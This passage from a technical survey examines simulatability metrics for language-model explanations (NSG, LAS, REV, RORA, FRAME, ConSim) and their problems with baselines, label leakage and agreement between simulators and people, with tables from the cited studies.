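The NSG becomes unstable as the baseline approaches 1. With 100 items and a baseline of 0.98, explanations can correct only two errors. If accuracy with explanations is 0.99, the NSG is 0.5. One more wrong prediction lowers it to 0, and a second lowers it to −0.5. With a baseline of 0.60, each wrong prediction lowers the NSG by only 0.025.

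Dividing by 1 − b magnifies any uncertainty in the gain. If the baseline is known exactly, a margin of error of two percentage points in the score with explanations becomes 0.05 in the NSG when b is 0.60, and 0.40 when b is 0.95. Uncertainty about the baseline increases the error further, because b also appears in the denominator. NSG is undefined when the baseline is exactly 1. It can also fall below −1. For example, a drop in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70 gives an NSG of −2.

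An NSG of 1, or 100%, may be unattainable because a task model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be predicted perfectly. The researchers estimated the highest possible NSG for two models by asking them the same questions repeatedly and assuming a simulator that always predicted the most common answer. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Their measured scores were almost the same, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but these are about 46% of the achievable improvement for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

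### When subtraction can change a ranking

Subtracting a baseline cannot change the order of explanation methods that share it. Suppose the same simulator predicts the same items with explanations from methods A and B, and its accuracy without explanations is b. The difference between the two gains is

(a_A − b) − (a_B − b) = a_A − a_B

Subtracting the same baseline b from both methods' accuracies does not change their order, and neither does dividing both gains by the same positive number, 1 − b. Raw accuracy, gain and NSG therefore all put the methods in the same order. Chan and colleagues compare accuracies directly for this reason, noting that the term without explanations is the same for every explanation.

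*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared explanations that highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of longer phrases. It trained one simulator for each explanation method and one without explanations, then subtracted the score of the simulator without explanations from each of the other scores. Pairs of phrases scored highest in 9 of 12 comparisons, improving scores by up to 7.9 points. The subtraction did not change the order of the methods, but it showed whether each was better than no explanation.

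Subtracting the same baseline from every explanation's score cannot fix a biased ranking. If a simulator gives long explanations higher scores regardless of what they contain, they will have the same advantage after subtraction.

Subtracting baselines can change the order of explanation methods when the baselines differ, as they generally do between datasets, simulators or task models. Hase and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable across datasets because the scores depend on task difficulty. Even within a dataset, their explanation methods did not strictly share a baseline, because each method had its own task model and they trained a separate simulator for each condition. The order can also change if a metric weights items differently for each method, as a score that adjusts for leakage may do.

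### Eighteen language models explain their answers

The main experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* compares task models, so the baselines differ. Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered questions with two possible answers and explained their choices. The questions came from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an original and a changed question. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as simulators, and the researchers averaged the simulators' accuracy before calculating the gain and NSG.

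Explanations helped for every task model when the researchers averaged over the datasets. The gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points mentioned earlier correspond to an NSG of 11% to 37%. These six models illustrate how the measures differ:

| Task model | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Accuracy with explanations (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
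| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9 | 82.1 | 9.2 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 10.0 | 32.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 7.8 | 30.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the highest prediction accuracy of the 18 models both with and without explanations, but it ranks twelfth by gain and tenth by NSG. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B have almost the same accuracy with explanations, but Gemma's gain is nearly 50% larger. GPT-5 nano ranks above Qwen 3 14B by gain and below it by NSG, although the differences are too small to establish which is better.

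NSG varied widely between datasets. Across all the task models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made the simulators less accurate overall. Gemma 3 12B's explanations increased the number of errors there by almost a third (an NSG of −30.4%).

For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users gave higher NSG than the reasoning the models had produced before answering, even though the reasoning was on average more than five times as long. Explanations also helped less as the changed question differed more from the original, as one would expect if they describe how the model treats one particular case.

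### Would any added text have helped?

Removing an explanation takes away its information, but it also makes the prompt shorter and removes an argument for the task model's answer. Subtraction cannot separate these effects. Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving the comparison group a placebo, and researchers can do the same with an uninformative explanation:

gain = (accuracy with placebo − accuracy with nothing) + (accuracy with explanation − accuracy with placebo)

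The second part is what the content of the real explanation contributes beyond that of the placebo.

Hong and Roth ran such a control for Llama-3-8B by replacing the most influential sentence in the passage with a random one. The influential sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points, and random sentences gave 4.5 on average. A sentence chosen without any knowledge of the model therefore produced about a quarter of the gain, and the remaining 12.5 points depended on choosing the right one. The random sentences may also have shown GPT-5-mini parts of a passage it could not otherwise see, so they are not a pure placebo.

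A stricter control uses a good explanation written by a different model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer to the same question. The comparison included only the top three models in each family and excluded simulators related to the model being predicted or to the one that wrote the explanation.

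| Family of the task model | NSG with its own explanations (%) | NSG with another model's explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Models' own explanations were better than those from other models in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short tenure, while Claude pointed to a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the changed question, the employee had a longer tenure and more education. All five simulators predicted GPT-5.2's answer to it correctly from GPT-5.2's own explanation and incorrectly from Claude's.

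The borrowed explanations still produced between 88% and 95% of the NSG, so most of the benefit did not require the task model's own account of its decision. They may have been informative, since models that give the same answer often have similar reasons for it. They may also have helped by making the simulators less likely to predict a change. A follow-up test could tell the simulators only that the model was confident in its original answer. If that produced much of the same gain, the reasons in the explanations would account for less of it.

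Requiring the same answer matters in this kind of control. A simpler method would shuffle the explanations across questions, which would preserve length and style, but many of the shuffled explanations would argue for the wrong answer. They could make the simulator less accurate than it is with no explanations, which would make the real explanations look better than they are.

Uninformative explanations can even get the highest score. Poché and colleagues tested a control in the version of ConSim that hides the class names. The control "explains" a prediction by naming the class, for instance by associating the label "Class_0" with "surgeon". This doesn't describe how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it outscored every real concept method because it revealed what the labels meant. Subtracting the same baseline from every method would have left it in first place. The control makes the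 problem easy to see because its explanations are obviously worthless as accounts of the classifier.

### Measuring information beyond a restated answer

Many machine-written explanations just restate the question and answer as a sentence. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses such restatements as the baseline. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the baseline text is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation scores well only if it adds something to the baseline text.

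To calculate the score, the researchers train two evaluators, both versions of the language model T5 Large. One reads only the restatement, b, and the other reads the restatement together with the explanation, r. Each assigns a probability to the answer, y, and the score compares them:

REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here g is the evaluator with the explanation and g′ is the one without. If the explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.8, REV is about 0.47 with natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, REV is about −0.92. A score of 0 means the explanation did not change the probability.

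When an evaluator already favours the right answer, an explanation that makes it more confident in that answer changes its probabilities but not its accuracy. On 250 explanations written by GPT-3, the item scores of two accuracy-based metrics were exactly 0 in 56% and 60% of cases, which left it unclear whether those explanations supported the answer.

The average REV score estimates a quantity called conditional V-information. As *RORA* (2024), a later metric built on the same framework, explains, V-information is the information about one variable that a particular family of models can extract from another. The conditional version counts only what goes beyond a baseline:

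I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

Each H_V is the lowest average −log(probability of the answer) that any model in the family can achieve when given the material after the bar. The result depends on the family, just as simulatability depends on the simulator.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues tested REV on commonsense questions with human-written explanations. REV gave bare restatements low scores, while two accuracy-based metrics gave them high ones. Crowdworkers also rated how much each explanation added on 230 questions. REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as the crowdworkers did, while the accuracy-based metrics reversed two of the four.

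In another control, the researchers used sentences from a knowledge base that contained the answer but had little to do with the question. These averaged a REV score of 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human explanations of the same answers. For a question about how dogs communicate, "Bark is covering" scored −4.37. However, REV does not check whether an explanation is true. For a question about where to put a car near a house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as high as the 0.48 for a sensible human explanation.

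The scores are also oddly high. Human explanations in the main dataset averaged 0.79. Since log g can never be above 0, the average −log g′ for the evaluator without explanations must have been at least 0.79. With natural logarithms, this means its typical probability was at most 45% for an answer that was already in the sentence it was given. Apparently the evaluator often failed to identify which part of the restatement was the answer, and some explanations may have scored well by helping it find the answer rather than by justifying the answer.

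REV also measures something different from the simulatability gain. The researchers trained its evaluators on correct answers and human explanations, not on the task model's outputs. A high score means an explanation offers new support for an answer, but a model could write a persuasive justification unrelated to how it chose its answer.

Chan and colleagues take the opposite view of restatements, arguing that a good metric should give its highest score to an explanation that only states the task model's predicted label, because nothing could be more consistent with the label than the label itself. REV is designed to give such an explanation no credit. The two positions are compatible if one metric is meant to measure whether an explanation matches the model's answer and the other whether it supplies reasons. The simulatability gain does not distinguish between these two properties, since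 a simulator that is told the answer will predict it correctly without any reasons.

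## What if the explanation gives the answer away?

Label leakage occurs when an explanation gives away the output that the simulator has to predict. Suppose a task model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question and its explanation reads "The answer is B". A simulator that correctly predicts 60% of the model's answers without explanations will predict nearly all of them with explanations like this one. The gain is about 40 points and the NSG is close to its maximum of 1, although the simulator has learned nothing about how the model chooses its answers.

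Subtracting a baseline score doesn't correct for leaked answers, because the baseline run contains no explanation and so no leak. Leaks raise the score more on hard questions, because the simulator gets more of those wrong without the explanation.

Some explanations leak the answer in ways that are hard to see. Pruthi and colleagues describe explanations that highlight the first word of a text when the model's output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. The highlights would look meaningless to a person, but a trained simulator could learn to infer the output from them. If researchers train an explainer and a simulator together, the two can develop a similar code, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

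Good explanations often reveal the answer. One task asks whether a sentence about a girl contradicts the sentence "A boy runs into a wall". The explanation "A girl is not a boy" is a sensible reason for answering "contradiction", but it also lets a reader guess that answer without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues therefore do not treat this leakage as a fault. Their metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), is meant to measure what an explanation's content contributes after accounting for leakage.

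### How LAS is calculated

The simulator first tries to predict each output from the explanation alone. The leakage indicator kᵢ is 1 if the simulator succeeds on item i and 0 if it fails. This divides the items into a leaking group of size n₁ and a non-leaking group of size n₀.

The researchers then calculate the ordinary simulatability gain within each group. With eᵢ for the explanation, the gain in the non-leaking group is

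LAS₀ = (1/n₀) × Σ (1[S(xᵢ, eᵢ) = T(xᵢ)] − 1[S(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ)]), summed over items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ is the same calculation for items with kᵢ = 1. The final score is the plain average of the two:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Here is an invented case with 1,000 items:

| Group | Items | Accuracy without explanations (%) | Accuracy with explanations (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 80 | 98 | +18 |
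| Non-leaking | 100 | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| All | 1,000 | 78 | 92.7 | +14.7 |

Explanations that give the answer away raise the simulator's score by 18 points, while the rest mislead it and lower its score by 15. The ordinary gain is 14.7 points, but LAS, which weights the two groups equally, is (18 − 15)/2 = 1.5.

The whole adjustment comes from giving the two groups equal weight. If the researchers weighted them by size, they would get the ordinary gain back. Writing p for the share of explanations that leak,

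LAS = gain + (½ − p)(LAS₁ − LAS₀)

In the example, this is 14.7 − 0.4 × 33 = 1.5. The two scores are equal when half of the explanations leak or both groups gain the same amount.

So LAS still gives credit for leaks. In the leaking group, "The answer is B" corrects every error the simulator would make without it, and half of that gain goes into the score. Pruthi and colleagues object that it is unclear how averaging solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, there is no non-leaking group and LAS is undefined. If 999 out of 1,000 leak and produce a gain of 40 points, the one remaining item determines half of the score. LAS will be 70 if the explanation corrects the simulator's prediction on that item, 20 if it makes no difference and −30 if it makes a correct prediction wrong.

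### High accuracy with a negative score

Hase and colleagues applied LAS to two datasets. CQA consists of commonsense questions with three options, like the one about marathon runners. In SNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

They compared human explanations with those from four systems built on T5. In the two multi-task systems (MT), one model learns both to answer and to explain. In the two serial systems (ST), one model writes explanations and another reads them before answering. Each type has a "reasoning" version (RE), which writes an explanation from the question alone, and a "rationalising" version (RA), which writes an explanation for a particular answer. For the human explanations, the simulator predicted the human label.

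| Explanations | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI LAS | CQA accuracy (%) | CQA LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4 | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| MT-RE | 93.7 | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |
| MT-RA | 100.0 | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| ST-RE | 93.9 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| ST-RA | 99.8 | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |

*Accuracy is the simulator's accuracy with explanations. LAS is in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.*

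On SNLI, the simulator was almost equally accurate with MT-RE and ST-RE explanations, but their LAS scores are 16 points apart. Hase and colleagues attribute MT-RE's low score to its non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator. LAS averages the accuracy gains from the leaking and non-leaking groups, so a score of −15.8 means the two gains add up to about −32. Unless the leaking explanations also did harm, the non-leaking ones must have lowered accuracy by about 32 points or more.

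The simulator was nevertheless wrong on only 6.3% of all items. If it was wrong on at least 32% of the non-leaking items, those items made up at most about a fifth of the data. The simulator can therefore be accurate overall even when some explanations are very misleading, as long as most of the others give the answer away.

The adjustment also changed how the methods ranked. On CQA, MT-RA explanations gave the highest accuracy, slightly above human explanations, but their LAS was 16 points lower than that of the human explanations. Each system produced its own answers, so part of the difference in accuracy may reflect how predictable those answers were.

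Penalising leaks during training had a modest effect. On CQA, the share of MT-RA's explanations that leaked fell from 86% to 75%, and the system's LAS rose from −1.3 to 3.1, not a statistically significant change. Hase and colleagues tried the penalty on both multi-task systems and both datasets, and only MT-RE on SNLI improved significantly, with its LAS rising from −15.8 to −10.1.

### What counts as a leak?

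The simulator classifies about 85% of the human explanations in CQA and about 97% of those in SNLI as leaking. Half of the LAS for human explanations on SNLI therefore depends on the roughly 300 of 9,824 test items whose explanations don't leak.

A small non-leaking group makes the score imprecise. Suppose 50 explanations out of 10,000 do not leak, and the gain on individual items has a standard deviation of 0.5. Those 50 items alone give LAS a margin of error of about 7 points, however precisely researchers measure the gain on the other 9,950. On a second set of SNLI items, the simulator was 99.9% accurate with MT-RA explanations, and the explanations' LAS was 2.7 ± 8.6, which is compatible with anything from substantial harm to a large benefit.

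The indicator can also be wrong, because it is only the simulator's prediction. With three options, a simulator that learns nothing from an explanation will guess correctly about a third of the time, and LAS will count those explanations as leaking. In one CQA example, the question is which place is likely to have more than just a kosher restaurant. The answer is New York City, and the human explanation is "kosher restaurant is not in new york city". The simulator classed this as a leak, but the researchers did not.

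When the researchers judged explanations themselves, they found that the simulator had missed more leaks than it had falsely flagged. On CQA, the final training settings gave no weight to predictions from the explanation alone, so the simulator was never trained on the task that defines a leak.

Another possible weakness is that LAS treats leakage as all or nothing. To check this, Hase and colleagues measured leakage as the probability that the simulator gave to the task model's output after reading only the explanation. The raw probabilities were mostly just above a third, the level of chance, so the researchers first rescaled them to match how often the predictions were right. They then sorted the explanations into evenly spaced bins by probability and averaged the gains across bins.

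LAS typically changed by less than one point when the number of bins varied from 2 to 100, and the ranking of the methods almost never changed. This is good evidence that the results do not depend on splitting the explanations into exactly two groups. But every version used the same simulator to measure leakage and gave each bin equal weight, so the check could not detect errors caused by either choice.

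*RORA* tested LAS more directly by deliberately leaking the answers in explanations of yes/no questions. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the original explanation lists relevant facts, such as that people can ride horses. The researchers compared it with the answer alone, a restatement of the question and answer, and the facts followed by the answer. They also calculated Rationale Quality (RQ). According to Chen and colleagues, who developed REV, RQ measures a gain against the correct answers without controlling for leakage.

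| Explanation | RQ | LAS | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.138 | 0.024 | 0.115 |
| Facts and the answer | 0.406 | Undefined | 0.119 |
| Restated question and answer | 0.376 | 0.131 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | 0.406 | Undefined | 0.038 |

*RORA uses a different scale from RQ and LAS, so scores are comparable only within a column.*

The restatements scored more than five times as high as the facts on LAS, which produced no score when every explanation stated the answer.

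RORA tries to remove the leak instead of averaging over it. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It is deliberately weak, so it should pick up shortcuts but be unable to follow an argument. The researchers identify the words it relies on most, and another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. The researchers then train an evaluator on the original and rewritten explanations, penalizing it for relying on whatever differs between them. The score is how much higher the evaluator's log-probability for the answer is, on average, than that of a model that sees only the question.

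Adding the answer to the facts hardly changed their RORA score, as a leakage control should ensure. The result still depends on how a model identifies the words that leak the answer. In the marathon example, "exhausted" is both the answer and part of the reason, so removing the leak could also remove the reason.

### Does a known leak get a consistent score?

Chan and colleagues designed FRAME to test metrics of this kind. It uses the task model's predicted label as a reference explanation, so it shows how a metric responds to an explanation whose information content is known exactly. Because they consider leakage a separate issue, FRAME cannot show whether a metric corrects for it.

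FRAME sets three requirements for a scoring method. When the label itself is used as the explanation, it should score higher than any other explanation. Its score should change if its meaning is changed, but not if it is only reworded. The label should also score about the same however accurate the task model is, and whether or not the model got the item right.

None of the existing metrics they tested met all three. One of them resembles the gain that Hase and colleagues used, but without the adjustment for leakage. Its simulators start from a pretrained language model and learn to predict the task model's labels. On SNLI, revealing the label raised the simulators' accuracy by only 9.1 points. The gain also differed by 33 points between items that the task model got right and items it got wrong. The simulator's task prior probably explains both results. If a simulator can already label most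 items correctly, revealing the label helps little except where the task model makes a mistake.

Chan and colleagues then replaced the pretrained simulators with ones that started from random weights and so had no prior knowledge of language. Revealing the label now raised accuracy by 54.8 points, and the difference between right and wrong items shrank to 1.9. The new metric did best on the first and third requirements, but on the second, a metric whose pretrained simulators had learned the correct answers did better on both commonsense datasets.

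Five annotators worked on 50 commonsense questions, both in plain English and in a cipher that replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet. The cipher was meant to keep them from using prior knowledge. Seeing the label improved their accuracy by 51.6 points in plain English and 71.6 in cipher.

However, a simulator that starts from random weights, and so has no prior knowledge, could do well on these tests by learning to recognise a label, yet still be unable to follow the reasons in an explanation. The first test also could not be applied to LAS in its current form, because every reference explanation leaks, which would leave the non-leaking group empty.

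### Hiding the class names

In ConSim, Poché and colleagues didn't show the simulator explanations of the test items, so none could leak a label directly. In some experiments, they also anonymised the classes so that the simulator couldn't label the texts from its own knowledge alone. A simulator with no examples or explanations should then score at chance. To do better, it has to work out what each label means.

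This creates another kind of leak, because an explanation can reveal what the labels mean without describing how the classifier assigns them. The simulator can then go back to classifying the texts itself.

The control that the 2026 replication calls classes-as-concepts gives the answer away by naming the class behind each label. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, Poché and colleagues found that when the class names were hidden, this control's average score was 0.022 above the best real method, a sparse autoencoder, and 0.138 above no explanation. When the class names were visible, its average score differed from no explanation by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

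By these figures, the sparse autoencoder scored about 0.116 above no explanation in the anonymised experiments. When the names were visible, no method differed from another, or from no explanation, by more than about 0.02. Most of the sparse autoencoder's advantage therefore disappeared once the simulator no longer had to decode the labels. Its explanations may still have conveyed something about the classifier, but the anonymised score cannot separate that from help with the decoding.

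Real concepts can reveal the labels just as plainly. In the example prompt in Poché and colleagues' 2025 paper, the top words of the important concepts include the occupation's name for nine of the ten occupations. For "dentist", they include "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth". The exception is "physician", whose concepts include "medicine" and "doctors".

Anonymising the explanations too would not solve the problem, because synonyms and related words would still identify the classes. The replication recommends including classes-as-concepts or a similar control whenever researchers hide the class names. If a real method cannot beat the control, its score is not evidence that it explains anything beyond what the class names mean.

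### Testing without an explanation of the item

In a counterfactual test where the baseline run already includes the original answer, the explanation "The answer is B" adds no information, though it may make the simulator more confident that the answer will stay the same.

An explanation may also state a rule that covers the changed question, such as "I say yes for every bird". If the rule is accurate, the explanation deserves credit because it gives real information about the model. But a model that had already seen the changed questions could just list its answers to them, which would be a leak, so researchers need to hide those questions until the model has written its explanation.

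Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at test time. During training, their students already have the task model's labels, so they learn nothing new from an explanation that repeats the label. To check this, the researchers made highlights that encode the label. They highlighted the first 10% of the words in a review if the task model classified it as positive, and the next 10% if it classified it as negative. A simulator given these highlights at test time could score 100%.

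| Student and number of training reviews | No highlights | Random | Label-coding | Task model's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 1,000 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 93.9 |
| BERT-large, 1,000 | 92.6 | 92.4 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| BiLSTM, 4,000 | 71.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| BiLSTM, 8,000 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 88.3 |

*Accuracy against the task model (%). The BERT students learned to direct their attention to the highlights, and the BiLSTM students learned to predict the highlights as an additional task.*

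The label-coding highlights made both BERT students less accurate, as one would hope. But they raised the accuracy of the BiLSTM, an older and simpler type of network, by 6.3 points when it was trained on 4,000 reviews. Highlights of the words with the highest attention weights in the task model raised it by 7.0 points.

The BiLSTM had no highlights at test time, so it could not have gotten the labels from them. Random highlights also helped by 4.7 points, so the additional training task probably accounts for much of the benefit. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline for this student than no highlights, and the attention highlights beat them by only 2.3 points.

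Explanations can also help a student by teaching it the task. When people supplied both the labels and the highlights for 600 film reviews, attention training raised a student's accuracy at predicting people's labels from 75.5% to 81.5%. If a task model is accurate, highlighting words that express an opinion could likewise make the student better at judging sentiment, and so better at matching the task model, even if the task model relied on other words. Researchers could test for this by training another student on the same task-model labels with highlights chosen by people. If it did equally well, the gain would not show that the task model's own highlights explain how it works.

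## How often do simulators and people make the same prediction?

Baselines and leakage controls make a simulator's score easier to interpret, but they don't show whether people would have made the same predictions. Only a few research teams have compared simulators with people item by item, and they mostly used T5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Some teams asked people to predict an output, while others asked them what an explanation implies.

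### Three researchers do the simulator's job

When Hase and colleagues introduced LAS, their leakage-adjusted version of the simulatability gain, they checked their T5 simulator against human predictions. The paper's first three authors did the same prediction task as the simulator on 600 items from CQA and SNLI. Some of the answers and explanations came from people, and the rest came from ST-RA, which writes an explanation for each possible answer before choosing one.

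Three different researchers each made one prediction for each item. One saw only the question, one saw only the explanation, and one saw both. This produced 1,800 responses in total.

The responses gave human versions of leakage and gain, the two quantities used to compute LAS. The gain on an item is +1 if the prediction is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise.

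The rank correlation between T5's results and the researchers' was 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the gain. Both are clearly above chance, but a correlation doesn't tell us how often the two gave the same result. The counts that Hase and colleagues published do:

| T5's gain on the item | Researchers: −1 | Researchers: 0 | Researchers: +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| 0 | 29 | 278 | 49 |
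| +1 | 5 | 104 | 50 |

T5 and the researchers had the same gain on 351 of the 600 items (58.5%), for a Cohen's kappa of 0.18. They agreed on leakage for 468 items (78%), for a kappa of 0.50. These percentages and kappas were calculated from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.

T5 matched the researchers on 58.5% of the items, but a rule that always answered "0" would have matched them on 73%, because their gain was 0 on 438 items. Such a rule would have a kappa of 0, however, so T5's results did carry some information about the human ones.

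It is harder for a simulator and a person to agree on the gain than on a single prediction, because the gain depends on two predictions. Suppose one is right and the other wrong on 15% of items without explanations, and on a different 15% with explanations. They will then disagree about the gain on 30% of items.

Some of the disagreement may also come from differences between people. The researchers' accuracy at the two tasks was only 70% on SNLI and 72% on CQA, and two people who are each right that often can easily give different answers to the same question. One researcher answered with the explanation and another without it, so some of the human gains may reflect differences between the researchers rather than the effect of the explanation. No two researchers made the same prediction from the same material, so the size of this effect can't be measured, and there is no figure for agreement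 between people to compare with the kappa of 0.18.

The sample was also unrepresentative, because the researchers chose items to roughly balance T5's different results. T5 labeled 64% of the sampled explanations as leaking, compared with about 85% of all the human explanations in CQA. The researchers agreed with 88% of T5's "leaking" labels but only 59% of its "non-leaking" ones. If those rates held on a dataset where T5 labeled 85% of explanations as leaking, raw agreement would be about 84% instead of 78%.

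### Explanations that affect only the machine

An explanation helped T5 and hurt the researchers, or the reverse, on only 11 items. Far more often, it changed whether T5 was right but not whether the researchers were. This happened on 56 of the 85 items where the explanation hurt T5 (a gain of −1) and on 104 of the 159 where it helped (+1).

Hase and colleagues give a reason for each case. When T5's gain was −1, the explanation had confused T5 but not the person. In one example, the task is to classify how "Taking a neverending break" relates to "Taking a break to watch some TV". The explanation is "Some TV is not enough to be on a neverending break." T5 was right without the explanation and wrong with it, while the researchers' result was the same with or without it.

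When T5's gain was +1, the person often hadn't needed the explanation. In one question, John found his old water hose near his car, and the options for where he found it are a garden shed, a hardware store and a garage. T5 answered correctly only with an explanation that named the garage, but a person can work that out from the car.

These reasons are plausible, but they may not cover every case. A human gain of 0 can also mean that the researchers were wrong both times, so an explanation that helped T5 may have failed to help them. The published counts do not distinguish between the two possibilities.

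The disagreements about leakage affect LAS more directly, because LAS gives half of the weight to the explanations classed as non-leaking. T5 put 214 explanations in this sample in that group, but the researchers judged that 87 of them (41%) leaked the answer. T5 also flagged 45 explanations that the researchers did not consider leaks.

### People predicted people better, and models predicted models better

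Hase and colleagues also compared T5's accuracy with the researchers' when each had both the question and the explanation. The researchers were better at predicting the labels people had chosen, and T5 was better at predicting ST-RA's outputs. The difference averaged 12.8 percentage points across the datasets and simulators.

T5 predicted ST-RA better than the researchers did but predicted people worse, and similarity is a likelier reason for this than training alone. ST-RA is itself built from T5 models, so the simulator may have shared some of its mistakes and its way of reading explanations, just as the researchers shared habits of language with the people who wrote the human explanations. T5 did have the advantage of training on thousands of examples, while the researchers had no training period. But T5 had also trained on people's labels, and the researchers still predicted those better.

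This result comes from only three people and one artificial system, so it is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, it limits what we can learn about human readers from a simulator. A machine might predict another machine well because the two are alike, and people could not get the same benefit from the explanations.

### Asking what an explanation implies

Chen and colleagues found that people disagree about what counts as a reasonable prediction. In one example, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The follow-up question is whether turtles can outlive sharks. Some annotators thought the explanation helped, since it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it was no use without the lifespans of turtles and sharks.

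To reduce such disagreements, the researchers framed the task as logical entailment, asking annotators whether the original question, the model's answer and its explanation together implied an answer to the follow-up question. Annotators were to accept all the model's claims and use their own common sense only for what the explanation left out. For example, if the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators should infer that the model would answer that pigs can too, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation is only that omnivores can eat meat, they should mark the question about pigs and chopsticks as impossible to infer.

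The rule about common sense can count an explanation as a failure even when the model's answer is consistent with it. For example, a model that believes pigs are not omnivores could answer "no" about the chopsticks without contradicting its explanation, but the annotators would infer a different answer. Chen and colleagues accepted this because finding out what a model believes about every follow-up question would be slow and difficult.

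Three annotators judged each follow-up. They were crowdworkers who had answered at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying test. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did the same task with similar instructions. The two datasets were StrategyQA, which contains yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and Stanford Human Preference (SHP), in which the model chooses the more helpful of two replies to an online post.

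| Cohen's kappa between | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and GPT-3 did much worse, especially on SHP. Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could stand in for human annotators. They suggested that its judgements on SHP were less noisy than people's and used it as the only simulator for that dataset, but kept human annotators for StrategyQA.

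### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A simulator that made no mistakes would agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because each person's answers contain that person's own mistakes. The agreement between two people is therefore not the best that a simulator could achieve.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that there are two equally common answers, that most people would choose the same one if they thought carefully, and that everyone's errors are independent. If a person gives this consensus answer with probability *p* and the simulator with probability *s*, then

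κ(person, person) = (2*p* − 1)²

κ(person, simulator) = (2*p* − 1)(2*s* − 1)

On SHP, the kappa of 0.265 between people implies that *p* is about 0.76, and the kappa of 0.296 between people and GPT-4 then implies that *s* is about 0.79. GPT-4 would be slightly more reliable than one annotator but would still miss the consensus on about a fifth of the items. A perfect simulator (*s* = 1) would reach a kappa of 0.51 with individual people, far above the supposed ceiling of 0.265. On StrategyQA, it would reach 0.71.

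Under the same model, if three people are each right 76% of the time, their majority vote is right about 85% of the time, which is a better standard of comparison. So on SHP, GPT-4 would be a reasonable replacement for one annotator but not for a panel of three.

These numbers are only illustrative. The real annotators had a third option, that nothing could be inferred, and errors may well be shared. More seriously, a consensus may not exist. Low agreement can come from careless mistakes, but also from two defensible readings of an explanation, as with the turtles and sharks. In that case, a simulator might consistently match one group of readers, and its kappa would look ordinary even though it failed to match the other group on every disputed item.

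Matching people on SHP is therefore weaker evidence than matching them on StrategyQA, even though GPT-4 exceeded the human figure only on SHP. The gap of 0.03 is also small, and the kappas are reported without margins of error. The answers that explanations implied matched the models' actual answers 89.0% of the time on SHP and 79.8% on StrategyQA, but some of that difference could come from using GPT-4 as the judge for one dataset and people for the other.

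### Summaries and medical advice

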